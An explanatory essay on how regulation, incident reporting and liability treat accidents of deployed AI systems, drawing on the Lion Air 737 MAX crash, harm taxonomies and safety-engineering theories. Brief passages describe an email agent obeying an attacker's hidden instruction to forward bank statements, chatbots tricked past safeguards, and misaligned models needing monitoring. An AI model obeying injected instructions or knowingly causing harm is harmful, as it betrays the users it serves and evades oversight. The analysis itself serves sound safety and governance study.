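# Accidents and malfunctions of deployed AI systems: how regulation, incident reporting and liability treat them

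## How industrial safety regulation works, and who does what in an AI product

An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes in real use without anyone intending it, whether the firm that put the system on the market, the organisation that deployed it or the person using it. The system may malfunction or act outside its instructions, or people may rely on it for something it does badly. Harm caused by carelessness is still an accident if nobody meant it. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a recognition system that mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate. McGregor began building the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such failures, in late 2018 because the AI industry was not collecting and learning from its failures as aviation and nuclear power did.

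Much of the thinking about how to regulate AI accidents borrows from those older industries. Their rules differ in detail, but five instruments recur:

- Approval before use. The maker may not sell or operate the product until an authority has accepted evidence that it is safe.
- Continuing duties on operators. Whoever runs the product must maintain it, train staff and stop using it when it becomes unsafe.
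- Mandatory reporting of occurrences. Operators must tell an authority about accidents, and about certain events that nearly became accidents.
- Independent investigation. A body that neither made, ran nor approved the product finds out what happened and recommends changes.
- Compensation. Somebody pays the victims or their families.

### Hazard, risk and the timing of rules

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a tank of chlorine or software that can push an aircraft's nose down. Risk is the likelihood of the harm combined with its severity. A chlorine tank is the same hazard in a fenced yard as it is beside a school, but the risk is very different. Safety engineers can rarely remove every hazard, so most of their work goes into lowering risk.

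Rules can act before harm or after it. Approval requirements and operators' duties apply beforehand, whether or not anyone ever gets hurt. They depend on a regulator who knows in advance roughly what can go wrong, and they impose costs even on makers of products that would never have injured anybody. Compensation lets the firm decide how to be safe and makes it pay after an injury if it gets this wrong, which only works if the victim can trace the injury to someone who can pay. The two approaches overlap somewhat, since a firm that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care beforehand, and reporting and investigation start from one event in order to prevent the next.

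### One accident, five instruments

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The fullest account is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator.

The MAX had larger engines than the 737 before it, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. MCAS was conventional software, not AI. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft carried two. The day before the crash, an engineer had replaced the left sensor with a refurbished one that read about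 21 degrees too high. On flight 610, MCAS therefore pushed the nose down more than 20 times, until the pilots could no longer bring it back up.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had approved the aircraft on 8 March 2017. Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe and the FAA had to check, though since 2009 the FAA had delegated part of the checking to people whom Boeing itself selected. Engineers sort each failure they can foresee into one of four classes of severity (Minor, Major, Hazardous, Catastrophic), and the worse the class, the rarer the failure has to be. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as Major, so the rules did not require two deeper analyses that are mandatory only for the top two classes. In one, engineers work out what would follow if each part failed. In the other, a fault tree, they start from the bad outcome and work back to every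 combination of failures that could produce it. Boeing drew no fault tree for MCAS, and KNKT judged that the part-by-part analysis could have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

A false reading from a single sensor could activate MCAS. Boeing's engineers had considered faulty sensors, but they treated the loss of one sensor and a false reading from another as independent events, and calculated that the two were extremely unlikely to happen together.

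The Major rating also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. On flight 610 the captain pulled back on the control column in under two seconds, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for a total of ten seconds before he used the electric trim switch, which could reverse the movement. Boeing's simulator tests had covered an earlier version of MCAS that could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. The final version could move it by 2.5 degrees, out of a physical maximum of 4.2, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the limit. Boeing never updated the central safety document to reflect the change, and the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about it.

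After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, accepted this and concluded that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the rules are at fault. KNKT found that the reliance on one sensor "met all certification requirements", but also that Boeing had not submitted required documents. The rules and Boeing's compliance with them therefore both seem to have fallen short. The problem with the rules is more troubling for anyone who wants to copy the system.

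The continuing duties fell mainly on Lion Air. The airline had contracted its maintenance to Batam Aero Technic, but under Indonesian rules it remained responsible for keeping the aircraft airworthy. Lion Air's manual defined a recurring fault as two occurrences in 30 days, while Batam's defined it as three. Batam's procedures required the engineer who fitted the replacement sensor to record the test values, but the engineer did not, and the photographs the engineer later offered as proof of the test showed a different aircraft.

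Boeing and the FAA also had duties after approval. The certified design included a warning for when the two angle sensors disagree. A subcontractor wrote the software, and in the version Boeing installed, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered this after the MAX entered service, decided it did not endanger flights and left the correction for the next software update. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA sent operators an emergency directive about repeated nose-down commands, but the MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, again after a false reading from an angle sensor, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

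Reporting might have prevented the first crash. The same aircraft had flown to Jakarta the evening before with the same fault, after the new sensor was installed. MCAS activated a dozen times before the crew cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, a step the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure credits to a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit. KNKT judged this a serious incident under the rules, which meant the airline had to report it and the state had to investigate. The captain's report mentioned that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, but left out the continuous stall warning, the use of the cut-out switches and the difficulty of controlling the aircraft. The manager on duty took it for an everyday fault. The safety department did not process the report until office hours the next day, after flight 610 had taken off at about 6:20 that morning.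 The captain had also left the missing facts out of the maintenance log, so the crew of flight 610 could not have learned them there.

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the state where an accident happens must investigate it. *Annex 13* (2024), published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, sets out the procedure. Indonesia therefore led the investigation, and other countries sent representatives, including the United States, where the aircraft was designed and built, and Australia, as ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records. According to ICAO, the sole purpose of such an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Other proceedings deal with blame and liability, and a 1994 amendment separated them from the investigation.

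KNKT published its report a year after the crash. It listed nine contributing factors in chronological order, stating that the order was not a ranking, and addressed recommendations to seven organisations, from Lion Air to the FAA. It traced the faulty sensor by its serial number to a repair shop in Florida that had probably miscalibrated it in 2017. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, to stay off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and to push the nose down only once per event. The findings and the redesign were useful but came too late for the passengers in Ethiopia. Because a careful investigation takes months, emergency orders are needed to reduce the risk in the meantime.

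Families of the Lion Air victims could claim a fixed payment from the airline, but larger sums took longer and required going to court in the United States. An Indonesian regulation of 2011 makes the airline liable for 1.25 billion rupiah, about $89,000, for each passenger killed, according to The Jakarta Post's *Why Lion Air must compensate victims immediately* (2019). Families do not have to prove that anyone was careless. But to collect the money, they had to sign away their right to sue the airline, its insurers and Boeing, as Star Tribune's *Victims' families pressed to sign deal* describes. Many sued Boeing in the United States anyway. The first 11 families settled in September 2019, as reported in DW's *Boeing settles first lawsuit over 737 Max crashes* (2019), and Boeing later said that it had resolved the claims for 171 of the 189 people on board. Some of those settlements reportedly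 came to about $1.2 million each, more than ten times the fixed sum, according to World of Aviation. In May 2025 the US Justice Department announced an agreement in principle under which Boeing would pay another $445 million to the families of both crashes and the department would drop a criminal fraud charge, Fortune (2025) reported.

### Who does what in an AI product

A hospital might buy a triage tool, software that reads a nurse's notes on each emergency patient and ranks the patients by urgency. The medical software firm that sells the tool rents the language model inside it over the internet from a large AI company. Five parties then have some part in what happens in the waiting room.

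| Role | In the hospital | Nearest counterpart on flight 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company that trained the language model | The maker of the angle sensor |
| Provider | The software firm that built the triage tool and sells it under its own name | Boeing |
| Deployer | The hospital | Lion Air |
| User | The triage nurse | The pilots |
| Bystander (anyone else the system can harm) | The patient | The passengers |

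One firm can hold several roles. A person who types symptoms into a public chatbot deals with a company that is both model developer and provider, and there is no deployer.

Aircraft, like AI products, can have long supply chains. The sensor on flight 610 had passed through a manufacturer, a sister airline in Malaysia, the Florida repair shop and a maintenance contractor. But in aviation nearly every company in the chain has a duty, and records track parts from one company to the next, so investigators could trace one small part back across two continents. Boeing had to answer for the missing warning even though a subcontractor had written the software. The triage firm is in a weaker position because it usually cannot look inside the model it rents, and the model developer may not know that anyone is using it to rank emergency patients.

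An angle sensor has one job, and a manual states how accurately it must do it, so a reading that is off by 21 degrees is plainly wrong. A general-purpose language model has no comparable specification for triage, because its developer did not build it for triage. The developer can also replace the model behind the triage tool overnight, and nobody has to tell the hospital unless a contract or law requires it. Boeing's new version of MCAS, by contrast, went through simulator sessions and reviews by several countries' authorities before any airline could use it.

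The users' training and licensing differ too. Pilots train for the particular type of aircraft they fly, although in this case Boeing, with the FAA's agreement, had left MCAS out of the manual. The nurse has a nursing licence but no licence specific to this tool. If something goes wrong, investigators have no flight recorder and must rely on whatever logs the hospital, the software firm and the AI company each happened to keep.

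Suppose the tool ranks a patient with a heart attack last, the nurse follows the ranking and the patient dies. This raises the two central questions about AI accidents generally. The first is how to classify such a death among the harms of AI, which also include deliberate misuse, harm from systems that work exactly as designed, and harm that builds up across many systems with no single failure behind it. The classification matters in practice because a law against criminals who misuse AI would not cover this death.

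On the second question, whether the five instruments fit AI at all, researchers who have studied the parallel lean towards yes. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and found those on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic", provided that regulators adapt what they borrow. The same works list serious obstacles, including the opacity of the models, technology companies' control over them and uncertainty about what "safe" should mean. These are mostly arguments from analogy, though, and the one practical trial has gone less well. Eight years after starting a database modelled on aviation's, McGregor reports that companies and governments have largely not joined in. McGregor attributes the companies' reluctance to compensation law, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use a frank written account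 of what an AI system did wrong against the company that wrote it.

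## Accidents, misuse, intended-use harm and systemic harm

The death of the triage patient was an accident, because neither the software firm, the hospital nor the nurse intended it. The same tool could do harm in three other ways. A nurse could type false notes so that a particular patient has to wait, which is misuse: a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The tool could also harm people while it works as designed and everyone uses it as meant. If the software firm built it to shorten the average wait, it might put quick cases first and leave elderly patients with complicated illnesses until last. This is intended-use harm. And if most hospitals rely on such tools for twenty years, nurses may lose the ability to judge urgency themselves. That would be systemic harm, which comes from many systems, users or incentives acting together and which nobody can trace to one failure.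 (The EU AI Act's "systemic risk" is a different idea, a legal term for the risks of the most capable general-purpose models.)

### How the division arose

AI researchers first used "accident" for a kind of engineering fault. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an accident as a situation in which a designer had a certain task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example. The designer may give the robot the wrong objective, for example by rewarding it for seeing no mess, in which case it may switch off its own vision. The right objective may be impractical to check often, because somebody would have to ask the staff whether each object on the floor is rubbish. Or the objective may be right but the training inadequate,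 so that a robot trained in offices behaves dangerously in a factory.

This definition gave researchers problems they could work on, but it mostly leaves out the people and organisations around the machine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original problems with real deployments and focuses on difficulties that such frameworks miss.

By 2019 most introductions to the subject divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved, when the chain of causes is often much longer. They gave the example of the railways in 1914. On one well-known but disputed account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely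 or not at all, which helped to start the First World War even though the trains worked properly and nobody misused them.

They proposed asking whether the risk would have fallen much if one person or firm had behaved differently. If not, the cause is structural, meaning that it lies in shared incentives and surroundings. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

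An accident that looks ordinary can also have structural causes. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that braking off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

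A structural cause, such as competition between carmakers, can therefore produce harm that is not systemic, such as a single road death. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, similarly argues that structure is primarily a way of looking at any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is "structural".

In practice people went on using structural risk as a third category. Legal scholars adopted the list of accident, misuse and structural risks, as in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The report concentrates on risks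 at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition covered. It includes little about harm from a single system that works as designed.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind keep misuse and structural risks as categories but split accidents into "misalignment" and "mistakes". In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" very broadly, for any case where the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training. In a mistake, the reason lies outside both. For example, an AI system that runs a power grid might overload a line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance. The researchers group risks by the remedy each needs, and they warn that the groups overlap.

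### Six mechanisms from incident records

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) starts from recorded incidents, whereas all of the schemes above started from concepts. Hoffmann's employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had already analysed more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from the patterns that recurred in those entries, then checked them against a fresh random sample of 200 incidents. Three of the mechanisms involve intentional harm (harm by design, misuse and attacks), and three involve unintentional harm (AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm).

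| Mechanism | Example | Nearest of the four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that make fake nude images of real women | Intended-use harm and misuse at once |
| AI misuse | Forum users clone celebrities' voices for hateful recordings | Misuse |
| Attacks on AI systems | Users trick a chatbot past its safeguards to get criminal instructions | Misuse |
| AI failures | Faulty software miscalculates home-care hours for over 19% of people in an Arkansas disability programme | Accident |
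| Failures of human oversight | Software flags 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious, staff confirm over half of the flags, and Britain cancels visas | Accident |
| Integration harm | Starbucks' scheduling software cuts costs as intended and leaves staff with unpredictable hours and pay | Intended-use harm |

AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. An incident can have more than one mechanism. In another 48 incidents somebody clearly meant harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether the developer had built the system to cause harm or a user had misused an ordinary system, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved.

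These counts reflect news coverage more than harm. The database depends on journalists, who prefer spectacular cases, so Hoffmann suspects that it contains too few integration harms. One such harm came to light only through a formal evaluation. After Chicago's police installed microphones that detect gunfire, officers had to answer about 70 alerts a day and took longer to reach people who had called 911. None of the six mechanisms covers systemic harm, because an incident database cannot record harm that doesn't happen on a particular day.

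Hoffmann also found that harm had so far depended only weakly on the model's capability, since many of the cases involved simple, single-purpose software. The sample predates the agent incidents of 2026, so this may no longer hold. Still, the finding is a good reason not to limit accident rules to the most advanced models.

### Whether "accident" excuses the people responsible

Harm can be hard to classify as intended or unintended, because some developers never consider what their system might do to people and others foresee the harm and go ahead anyway. Hoffmann acknowledges this but counts doubtful cases as unintentional, because outsiders usually cannot see firms' internal decisions.

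In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI safety researcher David Krueger argued that most of the danger lies in this middle. The post concerned catastrophes that could wipe out humanity ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), but the argument applies to smaller harms too. Krueger wrote that calling such a catastrophe an accident absolves the people who built and released the technology, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. In the discussion under the post, Krueger added that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Krueger also objected to "misuse", because it suggests a villain who wanted the outcome. Krueger expected a catastrophe to come instead from people who do not want one but will accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit.

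Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, replied to Krueger that when a product is involved, "accident" tends to imply that someone is to blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and they blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" sounds more as if nobody in particular did wrong, but he agreed that "accident" sounds blameless when no product is involved.

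Another reader, Olivier Coutu, wrote that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident", which Coutu thought implied that nobody should be blamed. Steven Byrnes replied that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, assigned a good deal of blame despite having "accident" in its name. Coutu would have preferred "incident" there too. Krueger called Shah's reply a good point, but still worried that "accident" leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. In a later note, Krueger narrowed the complaint, writing that the main problem was the use of accident and misuse as the only two categories, more than either word itself.

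Shah is right about the industries from which AI regulation borrows. KNKT called the loss of flight 610 an accident and still listed what Boeing, the airline and others had got wrong, while the families' claims went ahead separately. Writers on AI do not always use the word this way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as unintentional failures that happen despite developers' good intentions and reasonable safety practices. Harm caused by a developer's carelessness is then neither an accident nor misuse, so the scheme does not cover it. Krueger's objection succeeds against definitions like this one, and against any scheme with only two categories.

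It does not succeed against a definition that settles only whether anyone intended the harm and leaves fault as a separate question. Lawyers already have a scale for fault, which a participant in the discussion of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* set out in five steps. Applied to the managers who bought the triage tool, it runs as follows:

- Intent: they want patients to come to harm.
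- Oblique intent: they do not want it, but they know it will follow.
- Recklessness: they know it might follow, and go ahead.
- Negligence: they do not know, but should.
- Accident in the narrow sense: nobody could have expected them to know.

Reckless, negligent and blameless harm are all accidents in the broad sense. Oblique intent, in which someone foresees harm as virtually certain without aiming to cause it, is a borderline case. It is common in AI because developers often measure a system's failure rate before releasing it.

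### Four hard cases

Suppose an AI agent that manages a person's email obeys an attacker's instruction, hidden in a message, to forward bank statements. The attacker has misused the agent, and Hoffmann would count this as an attack, hence as intentional. But the user gave no such order, and from the provider's point of view the product failed. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which classifies thousands of AI incidents, in effect gives both answers. Its rules group attacks on an AI system with errors and malfunctions as "system failures", and a separate label records misuse by a third party. The paper also notes a confusion of roles in the AI Incident Database, which lists the hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems as deployers of that system, alongside Meta. It seems best to accept the double classification, because the provider can limit what an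 agent does in response to instructions in an email, while the police may never find the attacker.

The next case involves no attacker. The triage firm sells its tool for adults, but on a busy night a nurse uses it for a fifteen-year-old. Allmendinger and colleagues would record this as misuse, because they follow the EU AI Act's vocabulary, in which misuse means use that departs from the intended purpose. The nurse was trying to help, so if the ranking is wrong and the child suffers, the harm is an accident. A framework that confuses this kind of misuse with malicious use would apply rules written for criminals to the nurse. It would also let a provider avoid responsibility by describing its product's purpose narrowly, even when the departure is as ordinary as using the tool for a teenager in an emergency department. Carmakers cannot do this, because they must allow for the "ordinary abuse"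 of their vehicles even where a law or contract forbids it, as an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University explains.

Harm from a known error rate is harder to classify. Suppose the managers learn from a trial that the tool ranks one heart attack in 500 too low. Buying it is sensible if nurses working alone miss one in 200. If nurses miss only one in 1,000 and the managers want to save on salaries, buying it is at least reckless, and arguably worse, because some deaths are practically certain over enough patients. Each death is still an accident, because the tool did the opposite of what everyone wanted. But the managers knew the error rate when they accepted it, and a regulator could examine that decision before anyone died. The same is true of the Uber engineers' decision about the brake. One commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* refused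 to call that crash simply an accident, because the engineers must almost certainly have realised that the car would be less safe.

A final example is an employer whose software ranks job applicants by how closely they resemble its past successful employees, most of whom were men. The software does this accurately, and women end up near the bottom. Hoffmann counts biased output as an AI failure. Shah and colleagues place a similar example, biased loan decisions, under misalignment. For Amodei and colleagues it would be an accident caused by the wrong objective, and for Allmendinger and colleagues it is harm within the intended purpose. Intended-use harm fits best, because the software meets its specification and the specification is at fault. Engineers will find no malfunction to fix, and the harm will continue until the employer chooses a different specification or the law forbids this one.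 If the employer had specified equal treatment and the software had failed to provide it, the harm would be an accident.

Overlap between categories is harmless in a database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a database can apply several classifications to one incident because they answer different questions. Overlap is a bigger problem in a legal definition, because the definition determines who has to do what.

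### Three ways to treat accidents alongside other harms

#### Separate rules for each kind

The case for separate rules holds only if each kind of harm needs its own remedy and regulators can tell the kinds apart in time to apply the right one.

There is good support for the assumption that different kinds of harm need different remedies. Checking customers' identities would not have helped the triage patient, and testing a system's accuracy will not stop a fraudster from using it. Hoffmann concludes that one approach to every kind of harm "will fall short". Shah and colleagues give the clearest example of treating the kinds separately. They want to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. They propose better training to prevent misalignment, with monitoring in case the training fails. For mistakes, they recommend more capable systems and ordinary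 safety engineering: staged release, software that checks each action before it takes effect, and no AI at all where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic.

Sorting incidents into these kinds is much less certain. The hard cases fit more than one kind, and a firm has an incentive to choose the one that carries the lightest duties. In 48 of Hoffmann's incidents, almost a quarter of the sample, it is unresolved whether the developer or only the user meant harm, so a regulator does not know whom to pursue.

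Some harms may also end up with no rules. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside for the rest of their paper because they argue that existing safety practice makes severe harm from mistakes unlikely, as long as people keep applying it to AI. This is reasonable for a paper about harm on the scale of humanity, but a government with the same priorities would have no rules for harms like the triage patient's.

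The EU AI Act follows this pattern only loosely, because it sorts AI mostly by use and level of risk. It bans some uses of AI, which addresses certain intended-use harms, and it requires testing and risk management for high-risk systems, which mainly addresses accidents and foreseeable misuse.

#### The same duties for any severe harm

Alternatively, a framework can require the same response to every sufficiently serious harm, whatever its cause. The operator must tell a regulator, keep the logs, and stop using the system if the danger continues. The rationale is that people can see harm long before they understand its cause. The morning after a patient dies, for example, the hospital may not know whether the model failed, the nurse misread the screen or an outsider tampered with the notes.

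The Knight Institute's essay supports this order. It criticises safety arguments based on imagining how a model's capabilities might lead to harm, and recommends starting from the harm instead. The authorities responded to a levee break during Hurricane Katrina by building a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

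Sidhu and colleagues show that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU AI Act both define incidents mainly by the harm done, whether or not a malfunction caused it. California's SB 53 combines severity with particular causes, and it includes one kind of deception by a model even if it hurts no one.

A severity threshold works badly for harm that builds up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, found that sudden, newsworthy events that someone can take to court are more likely to be reported than harms that are gradual, private or so common that people no longer notice them. A threshold can also trigger reporting too late, because a hazard does not count until it has hurt someone. Aviation partly addresses this by requiring reports of events in which nobody died, such as the flight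 the evening before Lion Air 610. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends designing hazards out of AI systems altogether. After an event is reported, someone still has to identify the kind of failure, because the repair depends on it.

#### Priority for structural causes

A framework could instead start with the pressures that make firms careless. Its supporters assume that a few shared incentives cause many separate accidents, and that changing those incentives prevents more harm than correcting firms one at a time. The Uber crash fits this view well. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) goes further and argues that AI companies can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, "not through negligence or malice" but because of how they are organised. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) likewise treats accidents and misuse as the most immediate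 part of longer causal chains, in which social pressures and AI systems influence each other.

Much of this evidence comes from selected disasters. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, for example, relies on three. It is hard to know how dangerous the habits are without a comparison with organisations that had them and did not fail.

Allmendinger and colleagues offer broader but indirect evidence. American law requires listed companies to tell investors about risks that could matter financially. Across 1,901 AI incidents, the companies involved had disclosed the relevant type of risk, beforehand or soon afterwards, for 67% of system failures and 2% of harms to society such as disinformation and the concentration of power. This suggests that companies formally acknowledge a harm when it can cost them money. But a company can disclose a risk without reducing it, and the researchers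 could not observe the costs.

The most serious difficulty with this approach, which Shah raises in a reply to Krueger, is that blaming the structure means blaming nobody in particular. A regulator can order Boeing to compare two sensors, but there is no one it can order to ease competition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit that collective rules require an agreed definition of the problem, a way to monitor compliance and a credible punishment for violations. Firms and hospitals are also badly placed to address systemic risks. A hospital can check how the tool performs on its own patients, but it cannot measure whether nurses everywhere are losing their skills, so the Knight Institute's essay recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own uses of AI and not systemic ones.

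No law discussed here deals mainly with structural causes. Competition law comes closest, along with fines and liability, though their connection is less obvious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count fines and liability among the structural remedies because a rule that makes every firm pay for the harm it causes changes all the firms' incentives at once.

This makes the choice between the three less stark. For example, a duty to compensate people for any serious injury would depend on severity and also change incentives. For accidents, there is a good case for letting severity decide who must report and preserve evidence, so that a firm cannot escape those duties by disputing whether an event was an accident, an attack or misuse. The kind of harm matters later, when investigators know enough to say whether the provider should repair the model, the hospital should retrain its staff or the police should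 look for a suspect.

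## How deployed AI systems fail, and how machines fail

To identify the kind of failure behind an accident, investigators need a theory of how things go wrong. Safety engineers and sociologists have proposed several, but they disagree about whether an accident requires a broken part. This matters for AI because a neural network can do great harm even when nothing in it is broken.

### Broken parts and fault trees

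Machines mostly fail because their parts fail. Bearings wear out, wires corrode, and a manufacturer that tests enough valves can estimate how often one will stick. A fault tree, which Boeing never drew for MCAS, is a diagram that combines such figures into an estimate of how likely the whole machine is to fail. The bad outcome is at the top, and two kinds of gate connect it to the events below that could cause it. At an "or" gate, any one of several events is enough to cause the event above, so small probabilities roughly add. At an "and" gate, all the events must happen together, so the probabilities multiply if the events are independent.

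Suppose the triage tool ranks one heart attack in 500 too low and a nurse working alone would miss one in 200. The patient comes to harm only if both errors occur. If the errors are independent, that happens in one heart attack in 100,000. But the heart attacks that software misses are probably the unusual ones, without chest pain, which nurses tend to miss too. A nurse who has learned to trust the ranking may also check less carefully. If the nurse never catches what the tool misses, harm occurs in one heart attack in 500, or 200 times as often. Boeing's engineers similarly assumed independence about the 737 MAX's angle sensors.

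Fault trees are harder to apply inside the model, because a neural network consists of billions of numbers and none of them has worn out when the network gives a wrong answer. An engineer can treat the whole model as a single part and measure how often it errs on a set of test cases, but that rate holds only for patients who resemble the test cases. Fault trees remain useful for everything around the model, such as the servers, the alarms and the people who read the alarms.

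### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. His main example was Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other valves, which were closed, kept backup water from the steam generators. Each fault was manageable alone, but together they left the operators unable to understand what the reactor was doing.

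Perrow thought such accidents come from two properties of a system. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, where each step follows quickly from the one before, leaving no time to stop and think. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complicated, but a mistake in one department seldom spreads to the next. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power. More safety devices would not necessarily help, because each one adds more interactions.

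Matthijs Maas applied this theory to AI in a 2018 paper, *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'*. Maas argued that even narrow AI applications often belong to opaque, tightly coupled networks that operate under competitive pressure. Their errors can therefore spread quickly, and people may struggle to notice or contain them in time. Maas considered large failures inevitable but thought that choices about how to deploy AI could make them less harmful.

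The point about opacity fits AI very well, but coupling depends much more on the deployer. The triage tool leaves some slack if a nurse reads its ranking and can overrule it, and almost none if it orders tests and sends patients home by itself. A hospital can choose between these arrangements and a regulator can restrict the choice, so Perrow's pessimism seems less warranted for AI than for reactors. The theory is also hard to test, because its defenders can always say that a system with a clean record has not had its accident yet.

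### Lost control with nothing broken

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. The investigators' most likely explanation was that the jolt of the legs unfolding triggered the touchdown sensors, and the software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs, sensors and software had probably all behaved as their designers specified.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses this case to separate reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who run it, and a system built entirely from reliable parts can still be unsafe. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller can be a pilot, a program, a company or a regulator. It gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a picture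 of what it controls. Control fails when that picture is wrong, or when nothing enforces the limits that keep the system safe.

Leveson's method for finding such failures in advance is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The analyst lists the commands in the system and asks four questions about each one:

- What happens if the command never comes?
- What happens if it comes when it should not?
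- What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- What if it stops too soon or goes on too long?

The analyst then works out how each dangerous case could arise and what would prevent it. For MCAS, the second and fourth questions lead directly to the case where the system commands the nose down when the nose is not high, and keeps doing so.

Researchers have begun to use the method on AI. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues applied it and a more traditional part-by-part analysis to a text-to-image product. They found many of the hazards in the connections between models, users and development teams. Simon Mylius's 2025 paper *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examined a published plan for keeping an AI agent under control, and identified causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. Both studies were paper analyses,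 so they cannot show that the method reduces accidents.

Of these theories, Leveson's fits AI best, because the analyst can apply it without knowing why a network produced an output. The analyst needs to know only which outputs would be dangerous and what prevents them. The method is harder to apply to agents, because an agent with a web browser can do almost anything a person can do with one, whereas an autopilot has a short list of possible commands.

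### Five failures in ordinary use

Many AI accidents are fairly mundane. In October 2020 the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed a match using a camera that followed the ball automatically. The camera repeatedly followed the linesman's bald head instead, which annoyed supporters whom the pandemic had kept out of the stadium. This was an error on unfamiliar input. A model learns from examples, and when its input is unlike them it often produces an answer anyway, with no sign that anything is wrong. How much harm such an error does depends on what the model controls.

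A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing. American hospitals and insurers used software to select the patients with the greatest medical needs for programmes of extra care, but Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that the software predicted how much each patient would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The cost predictions were good, so testing their accuracy would not have revealed that the software had the wrong objective.

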